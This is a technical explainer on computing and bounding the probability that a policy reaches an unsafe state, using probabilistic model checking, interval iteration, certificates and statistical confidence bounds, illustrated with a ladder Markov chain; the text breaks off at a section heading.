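# Bounding the Probability that an AI Policy Reaches an Unsafe State: Model Checking, Simulation and Rare-Event Estimation

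## The probability that a policy reaches an unsafe state

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses its next action. In a robot or a game-playing program, the policy is often a neural network that takes a description of the current situation and returns an action. The agent's environment is partly random. Wheels slip, people step in the way and messages get lost, so even a fixed policy produces different runs. Some of those runs may end in an unsafe state, such as a collision, a mistaken payment or another outcome that nobody can undo. The policy's failure probability is the probability that a run reaches such a state.

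Technical standards for safety-critical systems already use safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes an early case in which analysts used a probabilistic model to check two airbag designs against such standards. For highly reliable systems, the probabilities range from one in a thousand down to 10⁻²⁰ or lower, according to *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a friendly competition between software tools for this kind of analysis.

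### From a decision process to a Markov chain

A state is a description of the situation at one moment, complete enough that knowing what happened earlier wouldn't improve predictions of what comes next. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. A Markov decision process (MDP) adds actions to a Markov chain. In each state the agent picks one of the available actions, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Whoever builds the model marks some states as unsafe.

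*Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2022) describes a robot on a grid of six locations. In one location the robot can go east or southeast. If it goes east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. Suppose we reduce the grid to three states, a corner, a goal and a hazard. If the robot goes east from the corner, it still stays put with probability 0.4 and otherwise reaches the goal. If it goes southeast, it reaches the goal with probability 0.9 and the hazard with probability 0.1.

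This MDP has no failure probability until a policy specifies which way the robot moves. Fixing a policy removes the choice and leaves an ordinary Markov chain, called the policy's induced chain. Under "always east", the robot moves from the corner to the goal with probability 0.6 and stays in the corner with probability 0.4. It may stay there for several steps, but it never enters the hazard, so the failure probability is 0. Under "always southeast", the same MDP induces a different chain, with failure probability 0.1.

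A policy can also choose actions at random or use memory. A robot that tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between east and southeast moves from the corner to the goal with probability 0.75, moves to the hazard with probability 0.05, and stays put with probability 0.2. A robot that tries east once and goes southeast from then on fails with probability 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. Its induced chain needs two copies of the corner, one for "has not tried east yet" and one for "has tried", because the next state in a Markov chain depends only on the current state.

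The construction is the same when the policy is a neural network with thousands of weights. Gross (2026) uses the tool COOL-MC in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*. The tool starts in the initial state, runs the network to get its action, adds the states that action can lead to, and repeats this for every state it finds. The resulting chain includes only actions that the network takes. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the network with a language model, and one of its queries is for the probability that a vehicle eventually runs out of fuel.

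A failure probability thus depends on both the policy and the environment. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the Storm model checker, illustrates this with a children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. In the same game, the policy that is best for winning picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.77, while a policy that aims only at the cherries does so with probability 0.91.

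If the policy is unknown or may soon be replaced, the analyst can take the worst-case probability over all policies, which is 0.1 for the robot in the corner. Baheri and Wei (2026) do this for agents built on language models in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, arguing that the model behind such an agent changes every few months. Their worst case covers only policies that stay within a list of permitted actions.

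### With a step limit and without

There are two versions of the failure probability. One is the probability that a run ever reaches an unsafe state, however long that takes. The other is the probability that it does so within a stated number of steps T. With s(t) for the state after t steps and U for the set of unsafe states, the second is

P( s(t) is in U for some t ≤ T ),

and the first is the same expression without the limit on t. The coin-tossing robot fails within one step with probability 0.05, within two steps with probability 0.06, and at some time or other with probability 0.0625.

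The gap is small there because every run soon ends, but it can be large in longer runs. A system that runs forever with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure at each step will fail with probability 1, so only the version with a limit is informative for it. Software agents have a natural limit, the length of the task, which Baheri and Wei use in their definition. They reduce an agent's transcript to a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has write access, and treat each combination of answers as a state. The unsafe states, in which an irreversible harmful call has gone through, are absorbing, meaning that no action leads out of them. A separate HALT action always leads to a safe end by handing control to a human.

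To put a requirement on such a probability, analysts write it in a formal language. The most common one is probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL. In it the sentence "the probability of eventually reaching a collision is at most 0.01" becomes

P≤0.01 [ F collision ],

where F stands for "eventually, at some future state". Writing F≤100 instead asks about the first hundred steps only. A further operator, U for "until", can express that the robot avoids collisions until it reaches its goal, and that it does so with probability at least 0.99: P≥0.99 [ ¬collision U goal ]. On an induced chain a PCTL bound is simply true or false. On an MDP with the policy left open, the usual reading is that the bound must hold for every policy. Tools such as Storm also accept the question without the threshold and return the probability itself, which is more useful to anyone who wants to know how much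 room there is to spare.

### The ladder

A small example called the ladder has a known answer against which each method can be checked. It is a Markov chain with levels numbered 0 to 8. A run starts at level 1, and at each step it moves up one level with probability 0.1 or down one level with probability 0.9. Level 0 ends the run safely, and level 8 is the unsafe state. The level can represent the number of unrepaired faults under a policy that usually repairs faults faster than they arise.

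Most runs end almost immediately without failing. The quickest way to fail is to go up seven times in a row, which has probability 0.1⁷, or 1 in 10 million. Six other paths reach level 8 in nine steps, one of them down, and they raise the probability of failure within nine steps to 1.54 in 10 million. With no step limit, the failure probability is about 1.86 in 10 million, or one in 5.4 million. This figure comes from solving a few linear equations and is exact apart from rounding.

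So the ladder comfortably satisfies the bound P≤0.000001 [ F level 8 ]. It violates the stricter bound P≤0.0000001 [ F level 8 ] but meets it if the requirement covers only the first seven steps, so a safety claim is incomplete if it leaves out the step limit.

### Four things a reported number can mean

A number reported as the ladder's failure probability could be any of the following, and the differences matter more as the probability gets smaller.

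| Kind of statement | Example for the ladder | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Computed value | 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ | An algorithm run on the complete model |
| Guaranteed upper bound | At most 2 × 10⁻⁷ | A proof that the model's true value is no higher |
| Confidence bound | At most 3 × 10⁻⁶, with 95% confidence | A million simulated runs, none of which failed |
| Point estimate | 0 | The share of failures in the same million runs |

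The first two rows look alike, and people often mistake a computed value for a guarantee. Many tools compute probabilities by value iteration, which starts from zero and raises the estimate toward the true value until it hardly changes. Hartmanns and Kaminski (2019), in *Optimistic Value Iteration*, point out that the usual stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶ generally has no formal relation to the remaining error. In their small example, the threshold is 0.05, yet the algorithm stops at 0.42 when the true value is 0.5. When the value is a failure probability, stopping too early understates the risk.

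A guaranteed upper bound also requires an argument, which a machine can often check, that the true value for the model is no higher. Even then, the model checker may return a wrong result. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025) lists ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding errors and faults in third-party libraries as possible causes, and supplies certificates that a separate, formally verified program can check. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) instead addresses rounding errors inside the solver. A bound can also be guaranteed when some information is missing. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) searches all joint distributions that fit the known facts about an agent's execution, and reports the highest probability of an unsafe state among them.

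A confidence bound involves two probabilities. In the table, 3 × 10⁻⁶ is the bound on the probability that a run of the policy reaches an unsafe state, and 95% is the confidence in the method that produced that bound. If many analysts each drew their own million runs and applied the same method, at least 95% of their bounds would hold. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) call a method sound only if its bounds hold at least as often as the stated confidence, whatever the true probability is. They found that many existing tools use methods that are not sound in this sense. Baheri and Wei's guarantee also involves two probabilities. With a chosen confidence over the logs from which they built it, the agent reaches an unsafe state with at most a chosen probability.

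A point estimate alone gives no guarantee about the true probability. A million runs of the ladder produce no failures about 83% of the time, and the resulting estimate of zero is arithmetically correct but useless as a statement about risk.

### Absolute and relative error

An absolute error is the difference between the reported probability and the true one, and a relative error is that difference divided by the true probability. The distinction matters a great deal for the ladder, but hardly at all when the true probability is 0.5 and the reported one is 0.500001.

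An absolute error of one in a million is more than five times the ladder's failure probability. A tool with that tolerance could report 0, which would imply that the ladder never fails, or 1.1 in a million, which is about six times the true value. Storm's default precision is 10⁻⁶. Volk and colleagues print the winning probability in the board game as computed by three of Storm's algorithms. The answers agree to six decimal places, which is excellent for a probability of 0.63, but the largest gap between them is about 3.7 in 10 million, twice the ladder's failure probability. Storm would not necessarily make an error that large on the ladder, but agreement to six decimal places would not show that its answer was right.

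For this reason, *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) judges an estimate by whether its error is probably less than a chosen fraction of the true value. An estimate of zero always fails this test, however small the true probability. The paper also gives the relative error of plain simulation. If p is the failure probability, the standard deviation of a single run, divided by p, is √((1−p)/p), and averaging n runs divides this by √n. On the ladder, the relative error of a single run is about 2,300, so an estimate with a relative standard error of 10% takes some 540 million runs. For a probability of 10⁻⁹ it takes about 10¹¹ runs. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) gives the same figure for a language model, where each run takes far more computation than a few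 steps on a ladder.

A million runs of the ladder cannot give a good estimate, because the result can only be zero or a multiple of one in a million, and one in a million is more than five times the true probability.

Absolute error is an adequate measure when the permitted error is much smaller than the limit being checked, but not when it is as large as the limit. For example, an absolute error of one in a million is small enough to check that collisions have probability at most 0.01. An upper bound does not need to be close to the true probability, as long as it is valid and below the limit.

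### Three ways to get a bound, and a doubt about all of them

Probabilistic model checking computes the failure probability from a complete model of the states and transitions, without sampling. Statistical model checking simulates runs of the policy and uses the number of failures to compute a confidence bound on that probability. Rare-event simulation changes the simulation so that failures occur often, then corrects the estimate for that change. Andriushchenko and colleagues explain that rare failures do not hinder probabilistic model checking, but a large number of states does, and that number grows exponentially as a model gains variables or components. Simulation does not need a list of all the states, but it works poorly when runs hardly ever reach the states of interest.

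Some people doubt that any such method can establish a very small probability for a capable AI agent. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a related result. It constructs a safe and an unsafe policy so alike that a verifier that can only run them may have to try every possible context to tell which is safe. The result is about a yes-or-no verdict, not small probabilities, so it does not settle whether the doubt is justified.

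The disagreement is about three points. The first is how large a state space an exhaustive method can handle, since a realistic agent has vastly more states than a ladder. The second is how wrong a rare-event estimate can be without any sign of error, since a simulation steered towards one kind of failure may hardly ever produce another. The third is the gap between a bound on a model and a bound on the world, which matters even in the board game. When Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary by 1/36 around 1/6, this uncertainty about the die alone meant that the best achievable chance of winning, 0.63 with a fair die, could lie anywhere from 0.43 to 0.80.

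## Computing the probability from a complete model

Probabilistic model checking accounts for every run that the model allows, including runs too rare to ever appear in a simulation. Because it doesn't rely on observing failures, it needs no samples, whether the chance of failure is one in ten or one in a billion.

If the ladder's unsafe state were at level 20 instead of level 8, the failure probability would fall to about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹, and a simulation would need about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ runs on average to produce one failure. A model checker would have to handle 21 states instead of 9.

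This method requires someone to write down the model and a computer to hold it in memory, which becomes the main obstacle for larger systems. Given a model and a policy, the model checker builds the induced chain, identifies the states whose failure probability is clearly 0 or 1, and solves a set of equations for the rest.

### Building the induced chain

Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, present a tool of the same name that connects the model checker Storm to policies trained by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error with rewards. The user describes the environment as an MDP in the language of PRISM, another widely used model checker. A description consists of rules, each with a condition, an action, and the possible next states with their probabilities. One rule covers all seven middle levels of the ladder:

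```
[step] level>0 & level<8 -> 0.1:(level'=level+1) + 0.9:(level'=level-1);
```

COOL-MC builds the induced chain from this description by running the network once in each state the policy can reach. It skips states that can't affect the answer, such as those after a collision when the question is whether a collision occurs. The tool uses only the network's output, so the network can have any size and architecture, as long as that output depends on the current state alone.

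The chain is often much smaller than the MDP, because a single policy visits only some of the states. In a taxi environment with 8,576 states, the policy that Gross and colleagues trained reaches 252. Building the chain takes longer than checking it. For a simplified version of the Atari game James Bond, COOL-MC took 1,997 seconds to build a chain of 159,744 states, and Storm then checked it in 0.28 seconds.

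Policies that choose actions at random need more care. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, include every action that the policy might take, and weight its transitions by the probability of taking it:

P(s → s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s → s′ | a),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. In their example, the policy goes up from position A with probability 0.3, and going up leads to position B with probability 0.2. This action therefore contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 to the probability of moving from A to B.

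COOL-MC originally kept only the policy's most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker compared this with a model that includes all the actions the policy might take, using a version of the game Crazy Climber, in which a player climbs a wall under falling objects. The collision probability was 0 with only the most likely actions and 1 with all of them. The query had no step limit, so occasional bad moves over a long enough run would explain the difference. The two models agreed on two other games, giving 0.7 on one and 0.84 on the other, so agreement on a few environments is not a good reason to keep only the most likely action.

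### Solving the ladder

Once the chain is complete, the model checker finds the states whose failure probability it can determine without arithmetic. It searches backwards along the transitions from the unsafe states. Any state this search does not reach has failure probability 0, because no path leads from it to an unsafe state. A similar search finds the states that are certain to fail. Both searches depend only on which transitions exist, not on their probabilities, so rounding cannot affect them. On the ladder, they determine the probabilities for levels 0 and 8, which leaves seven levels to calculate.

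This step also makes the solution unique. Level 0 leads only to itself, so any number satisfies its equation. If the model checker did not fix the failure probability there at 0, a probability of 1 at every level would also satisfy all the equations.

Let h(i) be the probability of reaching level 8 from level i, with h(0) = 0 and h(8) = 1. For the levels in between,

h(i) = 0.1 · h(i+1) + 0.9 · h(i−1).

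Rearranging gives

h(i+1) − h(i) = 9 · (h(i) − h(i−1)).

So each gap between neighbouring levels is nine times the gap below it, because a step down is nine times as likely as a step up. Call this ratio r. The lowest gap is h(1) itself, the next is r · h(1), and the eight gaps together must add up to 1:

h(1) · (1 + r + r² + … + r⁷) = 1.

The sum in brackets equals (r⁸ − 1)/(r − 1), and therefore

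h(1) = (r − 1)/(r⁸ − 1) = 8/43,046,720 ≈ 1.86 × 10⁻⁷.

The same calculation gives the probability from every other level, such as about 1.5 in 10,000 from level 4 and about 1 in 9 from level 7. Realistic models rarely have such a simple formula, but their equations have the same form, with one unknown for each undecided state.

### Maximum and minimum probabilities

Sometimes the policy is not fixed, or only partly fixed. The failure probability is then a range, and the model checker computes its two ends. Suppose that at every level of the ladder a repair crew can either work normally, which leaves the probability of moving up at 0.1, or hurry, which raises it to 0.2. The equation for the maximum takes the larger of two averages at each level:

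h(i) = max { 0.1 · h(i+1) + 0.9 · h(i−1), 0.2 · h(i+1) + 0.8 · h(i−1) }.

A crew that always hurries has r = 4 and the maximum failure probability, 3/65,535, or about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. A crew that never hurries has the minimum, 1.86 × 10⁻⁷. A crew that hurries only some of the time, for whatever reason, has a probability between these two. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) notes that, for questions of this kind, some policy that looks only at the current state attains the maximum. The bound therefore also covers policies with memory, but it can be far too pessimistic for a particular policy. For a crew that never hurries, the failure probability is almost 250 times lower than the bound.

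Open choices can also represent uncertainty about which action a known policy will take. Gross and colleagues consider a taxi without an exact fuel sensor. They group the fuel levels 8, 9 and 10, allow any action the trained policy would take at one of those levels, and compute the best and worst results.

### Why value iteration can stop too early

A program can solve the equations exactly by working with fractions, but the fractions may become very long, and many large models are hard to solve exactly. PRISM and Storm use value iteration by default, which starts with the value 1 for the unsafe states and 0 for all others. Each round replaces the value of every undecided state with the average of its successors' values, weighted by the transition probabilities. If the model leaves a choice open in a state, value iteration takes the largest or smallest average among the options.

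After k rounds, the value of a state is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within k steps. On the ladder, the value of level 1 stays at 0 for six rounds, because a run from level 1 needs at least seven steps to fail. For a requirement with a limit of 200 steps, 200 rounds give the answer, so the computation needs no separate stopping rule.

Without a step limit, value iteration needs a stopping rule. It usually stops when no value has changed by more than a small threshold, such as 10⁻⁶, in the last round. This rule can give a very wrong answer even when the model has only one undecided state. Suppose that at each step a system fails with probability 5 × 10⁻⁷, ends safely with the same probability, and otherwise stays as it is. The probability that it eventually fails is 0.5. In the first round, value iteration moves from 0 to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Because that change is below the threshold,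 the algorithm stops and returns 5 × 10⁻⁷, which is a millionth of the correct value.

Established tools make this kind of error too. Quatmann and Katoen ran PRISM and Storm on a small MDP in which the correct maximum probability is 0.3/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.75. With the precision set to 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the stated precision. Setting it to 10⁻⁸ gave 0.7497, which is closer, but that setting doesn't guarantee accuracy either.

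The ladder is an easy case because runs on it end quickly, so later rounds add little. With a threshold of 10⁻⁶, the usual rule stops after 16 rounds at 1.85 × 10⁻⁷, only 0.6% too low. A user who did not know the true value could not tell that this answer was accurate.

### Bounds from both sides

Interval iteration runs value iteration twice, once from below and once from above. The run from above starts every undecided state at 1 and decreases from there. After every round, the true probability lies between the two values, so the gap between them bounds the error, and the algorithm can stop when the gap is small enough.

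When the model has open choices, the upper values can get stuck at 1. This happens when a policy can stay within a group of states forever, because each state's high value can then be derived from the high values of other states in the group. Model checkers avoid this by first merging each such group into a single state.

The guarantee can take a long time to obtain. In the one-state system above, the gap shrinks by only a millionth of its size per round, so it takes about 13.8 million rounds to fall to 10⁻⁶. On the MDP where the usual rule returned 0.7248, PRISM and Storm needed roughly 300,000 rounds of interval iteration to get within 10⁻⁶ of the right answer.

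Quatmann and Katoen's own method, sound value iteration, is often faster. For each state s it keeps track of two numbers: Fₖ(s), the probability of having failed within k steps, and Uₖ(s), the probability of still being undecided after k steps. The runs that are no longer undecided show what share of settled runs ends in failure, and the largest such share over all states limits what the undecided runs can still add:

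failure probability ≤ Fₖ + Uₖ · max over s of Fₖ(s) / (1 − Uₖ(s)),

where Fₖ and Uₖ without a state refer to the initial state. Replacing the maximum with the minimum gives a lower bound. In the one-state system, half of the runs that settle in the first round are failures. Both bounds are therefore 0.5 after one round instead of 13.8 million. On practical benchmarks the gain is much more modest, a speed-up of about 20% on average over interval iteration.

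None of this helps if the permitted error is larger than the probability being computed. If interval iteration on the ladder stops once the two values for level 1 are within the customary 10⁻⁶ of each other, it stops after 19 rounds, with a lower bound of 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ and an upper bound of 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. Both bounds are correct, and the upper one proves that the ladder fails less than once in a million runs. But the upper bound is almost five times the true value, and the midpoint, which Quatmann and Katoen's version of the algorithm returns when a user asks for a single number, is almost three times the true value.

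Limiting the relative error fixes this. The algorithm in *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Hartmanns, 2021) stops when the gap between the bounds, divided by the lower bound, falls below a threshold. The paper gives 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ as common choices for that threshold. On the ladder, this takes 33 rounds for 10⁻³ and 45 for 10⁻⁶, and the extra work is trivial for a model of this size.

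### Rounding errors

The bounds from interval iteration are guaranteed in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Most programs store a number in 64 bits, which is enough for about 16 significant digits. Even the ladder's 0.1 has no exact binary form. The format stores 1.86 × 10⁻⁷ as precisely as 0.186, but a program can lose a tiny number entirely when it adds it to a large one.

Hartmanns demonstrates this with a small chain in which three one-in-a-million probabilities multiply, so that the chain reaches its goal with probability 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸. He used three model checkers to test whether that probability is at most 1/2, which it is not. Storm returned yes, both in its default configuration and with the option for a sound algorithm, and gave the correct answer only when it used exact fractions. In the same way, a program that computed the 20-level ladder's failure probability as 1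 minus the probability of ending safely would return 0.

Hartmanns solves this by rounding every operation on the lower values down and every operation on the upper values up, so the interval always contains the true probability. All his versions with this change returned "unknown" for the chain with probability 1/2 + 10⁻¹⁸, which is the right answer at that precision. Sometimes the bounds stop moving before they are as close as the user wanted, and the program has to return the wider interval.

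Directed rounding used to be slow because the processor had to switch rounding modes repeatedly. On an Intel laptop, this roughly doubled the running time even with carefully written code. Newer instructions that specify the rounding direction for each operation removed almost all of the extra time.

### Proofs and certificates

Even a correct algorithm can be implemented incorrectly. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (2025) reports that the published pseudocode for sound value iteration contains a small omission, which causes trouble on only one of 78 benchmark models. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that the numbers its own implementation returns are lower and upper bounds. The proof extends from the mathematical definition of an MDP down to low-level code with directed rounding.

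This verified program ran about as fast as two unverified versions on 49 benchmark problems, although verified programs are often orders of magnitude slower than ordinary ones. The problems had between one million and 100 million states, and the program finished each within ten minutes. The proof does not cover the code that reads the model, simplifies it and converts its probabilities into 64-bit numbers, so an error there could still produce a correct bound for the wrong model.

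Another option is to leave the model checker unverified and have a separate program check a certificate. To certify an upper bound, the model checker assigns a number x(s) between 0 and 1 to every state s. The number must be 1 in unsafe states, and in every other state it must be at least the average of x over the next states, weighted by their probabilities. If these conditions hold everywhere, the probability of failure from s is at most x(s), because x cannot rise on average during a run and equals 1 whenever a run fails.

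The ladder has a certificate that a reader can check by hand. Assign the number 9ⁱ⁻⁸ to level i. Level 8 then has the value 1, and for every level from 1 to 7

0.1 · 9ⁱ⁻⁷ + 0.9 · 9ⁱ⁻⁹ = 9ⁱ⁻⁸,

so the condition holds. Level 0 leads only to itself and meets the condition automatically. This proves that the ladder fails from level 1 with probability at most 9⁻⁷, or about 2.09 × 10⁻⁷, which is 12.5% above the true value. The check requires no knowledge of how anyone found the numbers. The exact solution h is also a valid certificate, and a tighter one.

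Lower bounds need additional evidence, because assigning the value 1 to every state also satisfies the equations. A certificate for a lower bound therefore includes a second number for each state to show that the target can be reached.

*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* adds such certificates to Storm and checks them in exact fractions. Storm solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems with at least one of two recommended methods. Ordinary interval iteration produced many invalid certificates because of rounding. With exact arithmetic, every certificate was valid, and producing one usually took at most twice as long as a plain computation. The certificates also exposed bugs in the code during development. This is probably the most useful form of result for a safety case, since a regulator could check the bound without trusting the developer's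 software. The regulator would still have to trust the translation from the PRISM description into the list of states, which neither Storm nor the certificate checker verifies.

### Learned policies checked in 2026

Three studies from 2026 apply COOL-MC to neural networks, each on a computer with 16 GB of memory available. The table gives the main results.

| Environment and question | States in the full MDP | Learned policy | Best possible policy |
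|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis treatment: patient survives | 717 | 0.8751 | 0.8751 |
| Platelet stock: runs out within 200 steps | 1,684,220 | 0.029 | 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Frozen lake: agent reaches the goal | 17 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| Taxi: completes two jobs | 8,560 | 1 | 1 |
| Stock market: trader reaches the target capital | 14,551 | 1 | 1 |

The sepsis model comes from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. Its states are clusters of similar patient conditions, and its 25 actions combine five doses of fluids with five doses of drugs that raise blood pressure. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, first computed the range of survival probabilities over all policies in the model, which runs from 0.633 to 0.8751. He then trained a policy network with four layers of 512 neurons. The chain induced by this policy contains all 717 of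 the model's states but only 35,045 of its 112,821 transitions, and the policy's survival probability equals the maximum.

That match is less impressive than it sounds, because the network first learned to imitate the optimal policy that Storm had computed, and a filter replaced every suboptimal action during further training. The check does confirm that the network learned the policy. Further tests showed that the network relies mostly on the previous dose of fluids rather than on the patient's condition, a weakness that a perfect score in the model does not reveal.

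Platelets for transfusion keep for only about five days, so a blood bank that orders too many wastes them and one that orders too few may run out. Gross (2026), in *COOL-MC*, trained a network to place the orders and checked it over 200 steps, which correspond to 100 days. The network reaches only 5,209 of the model's 1,684,220 states. Under its orders, the blood bank has a 2.9% probability of running out and a 1.1% probability of filling its storage completely. In about half of the shortages, stock drops straight from five or more units to zero, so a human supervisor would get no warning.

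The optimal policy for the same model runs out with a probability of about 3.14 × 10⁻¹⁰. Simulation would need about three billion runs on average to produce one shortage, whereas Storm computed the probability without sampling. The figure applies to the model, which cuts off daily demand at 20 units, and not to a real blood bank. The trained network performs far worse than the optimal policy. Its shortage probability of 2.9% might look acceptable to someone who had only simulated the network and did not know that the model allows a policy with a shortage probability almost a hundred million times lower.

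Model checking can also find rare behaviour that is not a failure. The trained network sometimes orders 19 units, but it first does so after about 400 million steps on average. A tester who watched it for a million steps would most likely conclude that it never does.

In the experiments on weight-space programming, Gross gave two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, a description of the environment and had them write out the weights of a small network as numbers, instead of training the network. Each model did this three times for each of three environments, and all 18 networks came within 10⁻⁴ of the best possible probability at the first attempt. Gross chose that margin to allow for Storm's numerical error, but it would be far too wide for the ladder.

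The results also show that a policy's accuracy, meaning the share of states in which it picks an optimal action, is a poor guide to its safety. Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states where mistakes did no harm. Gross also added a safety requirement that the taxi must never carry a passenger when it has fewer than four units of fuel. One network met this requirement with probability 1 but had an accuracy of 37.9%. The language model then edited the weights to correct the mistakes, which raised the accuracy to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After COOL-MC reported the violation, the language model repaired the network in one further round.

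## Bounding the probability from ordinary simulation runs

Every result in the previous section required a written model of the environment and enough computer memory to store the induced chain. Statistical model checking needs only a simulator that can start a run, carry out the policy's actions and report whether the run failed.

Simulation can be run on a black-box policy, since all it needs from the policy is an action for each observation. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) considers buyers such as telecoms operators, who get control policies for their radio networks from several vendors. To protect their intellectual property, the vendors may supply a policy as a sealed program or a remote service, which the operator can query without being able to inspect the policy's weights.

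The formulas below don't depend on the number of states. A simulator stores only the current state of a run, so its memory use stays constant however large the model is. Suppose each level of the ladder stood for a billion states of a machine, all with the same chance of moving up. Listing those states would exhaust the memory of most computers, but a simulation would need the same number of runs as before.

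The simulator must recognise when a run is over. This is easy when the requirement has a step limit. It is also easy on the ladder, where every run ends at level 0 or level 8, after 1.25 steps on average. In a model where runs can circle among safe states forever, the simulator must detect that failure has become impossible. Budde and colleagues note that this can require storing the visited states, which removes simulation's memory advantage.

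Simulation also requires a fixed policy, because it can't search for the worst one. If a model leaves choices open, many tools choose at random. On the ladder, a repair crew that decides at each step whether to hurry by tossing a coin fails with probability 4.4 × 10⁻⁶. A crew that always hurries fails ten times as often, so simulating the first crew would give no bound for the second.

### From a count of failures to a bound

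The formulas assume that the runs are independent and that each has the same failure probability p. GS and colleagues meet these conditions by resetting the simulator to a fresh random state before every run. Accidentally reusing one random seed for a million runs would produce the same run a million times.

For a very safe policy, the usual outcome is n runs and no failures. This has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p for which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

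(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If the true p were higher than this, the probability of a clean record would be below 5%, so at most one analysis in twenty produces a bound that is too low. A million clean runs of the ladder therefore give the bound of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Raising the confidence level increases the bound only modestly, to 4.6/n at 99% and 6.9/n at 99.9%. Reducing the bound tenfold at the same confidence level takes ten times as many runs.

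The Clopper-Pearson interval, published in 1934, extends this reasoning to any number of failures k. Let δ be the permitted error probability, such as 0.05. The one-sided upper limit is the p that solves

Σ (from j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing k failures or fewer. With k = 0 only one term remains, and the equation is the one above. An interval with both a lower and an upper limit uses δ/2 on each side, and most software computes it from the beta distribution:

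lower limit = B(δ/2; k, n − k + 1), upper limit = B(1 − δ/2; k + 1, n − k),

where B(q; a, b) is the value below which a beta distribution with parameters a and b has probability q. The lower limit is 0 when k = 0. The two-sided version is slightly more cautious at the top, giving 3.7/n after a clean record instead of 3/n.

These limits used to be slow to compute for large n. Chen, Zhou and Aravena (2003), in *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis*, derived a replacement that is simple enough to calculate by hand and still guarantees the stated confidence. When no run reaches an unsafe state, its upper limit is about a third higher than the two-sided Clopper-Pearson limit.

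A test plan that allows no failures can reject a system that is safe enough. The ladder meets the requirement of a failure probability of at most one in a million. Three million runs without a failure would support that claim at 95% confidence, but the ladder has only a 57% chance of completing them all without one. A plan that allows a few failures needs more runs but is more likely to succeed.

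| Failures allowed | Runs needed to support "at most 10⁻⁶" | Chance that the ladder passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 57% |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 78% |
| 2 | 6.3 million | 89% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 94% |
| 4 | 9.2 million | 97% |

The analyst has to choose a row before starting.

### The Okamoto bound

Many tools use a simpler formula, which Okamoto proved in 1959 and which is a special case of Hoeffding's inequality. It limits the probability that the observed share of failures, k/n, is too high by ε or more:

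P( k/n − p ≥ ε ) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

The proof starts from Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds c times its mean with probability at most 1/c. Let X be 1 for a run that fails and 0 for any other run. Applying the inequality to e^(λ(k − np)), for any positive λ, bounds the probability by e^(−λnε) times the n-th power of the mean of e^(λ(X − p)). That mean is never larger than e^(λ²/8), whatever p is. Setting λ = 4ε then gives an exponent of −4nε² + 2nε² = −2nε². The same limit holds for a share that is too low by ε. Giving each side half of the permitted error leads to

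n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

For 95% confidence and an error of 0.01, this requires 18,445 runs. Budde and colleagues compare it with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which needs at most 9,701. This maximum is known because *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) proved that the Clopper-Pearson interval is widest when exactly half of the runs fail. The interval is much narrower when failures are rare, extending only from 0 to 0.00038 if none of the 9,701 runs fails.

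The width of the Okamoto interval doesn't depend on the outcomes of the runs, except where the interval is cut off at 0 or 1. The factor e^(λ²/8) allows for the most variable case, a fair coin, whose variance is 0.25. A single run of the ladder has a variance about 1.3 million times smaller, but this doesn't narrow the interval. After a million runs without a failure, the one-sided Okamoto bound is 0.0012, about 400 times the Clopper-Pearson bound. Both bounds are valid, but the Okamoto bound is too loose to be useful for rare failures.

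### How many runs the ladder needs

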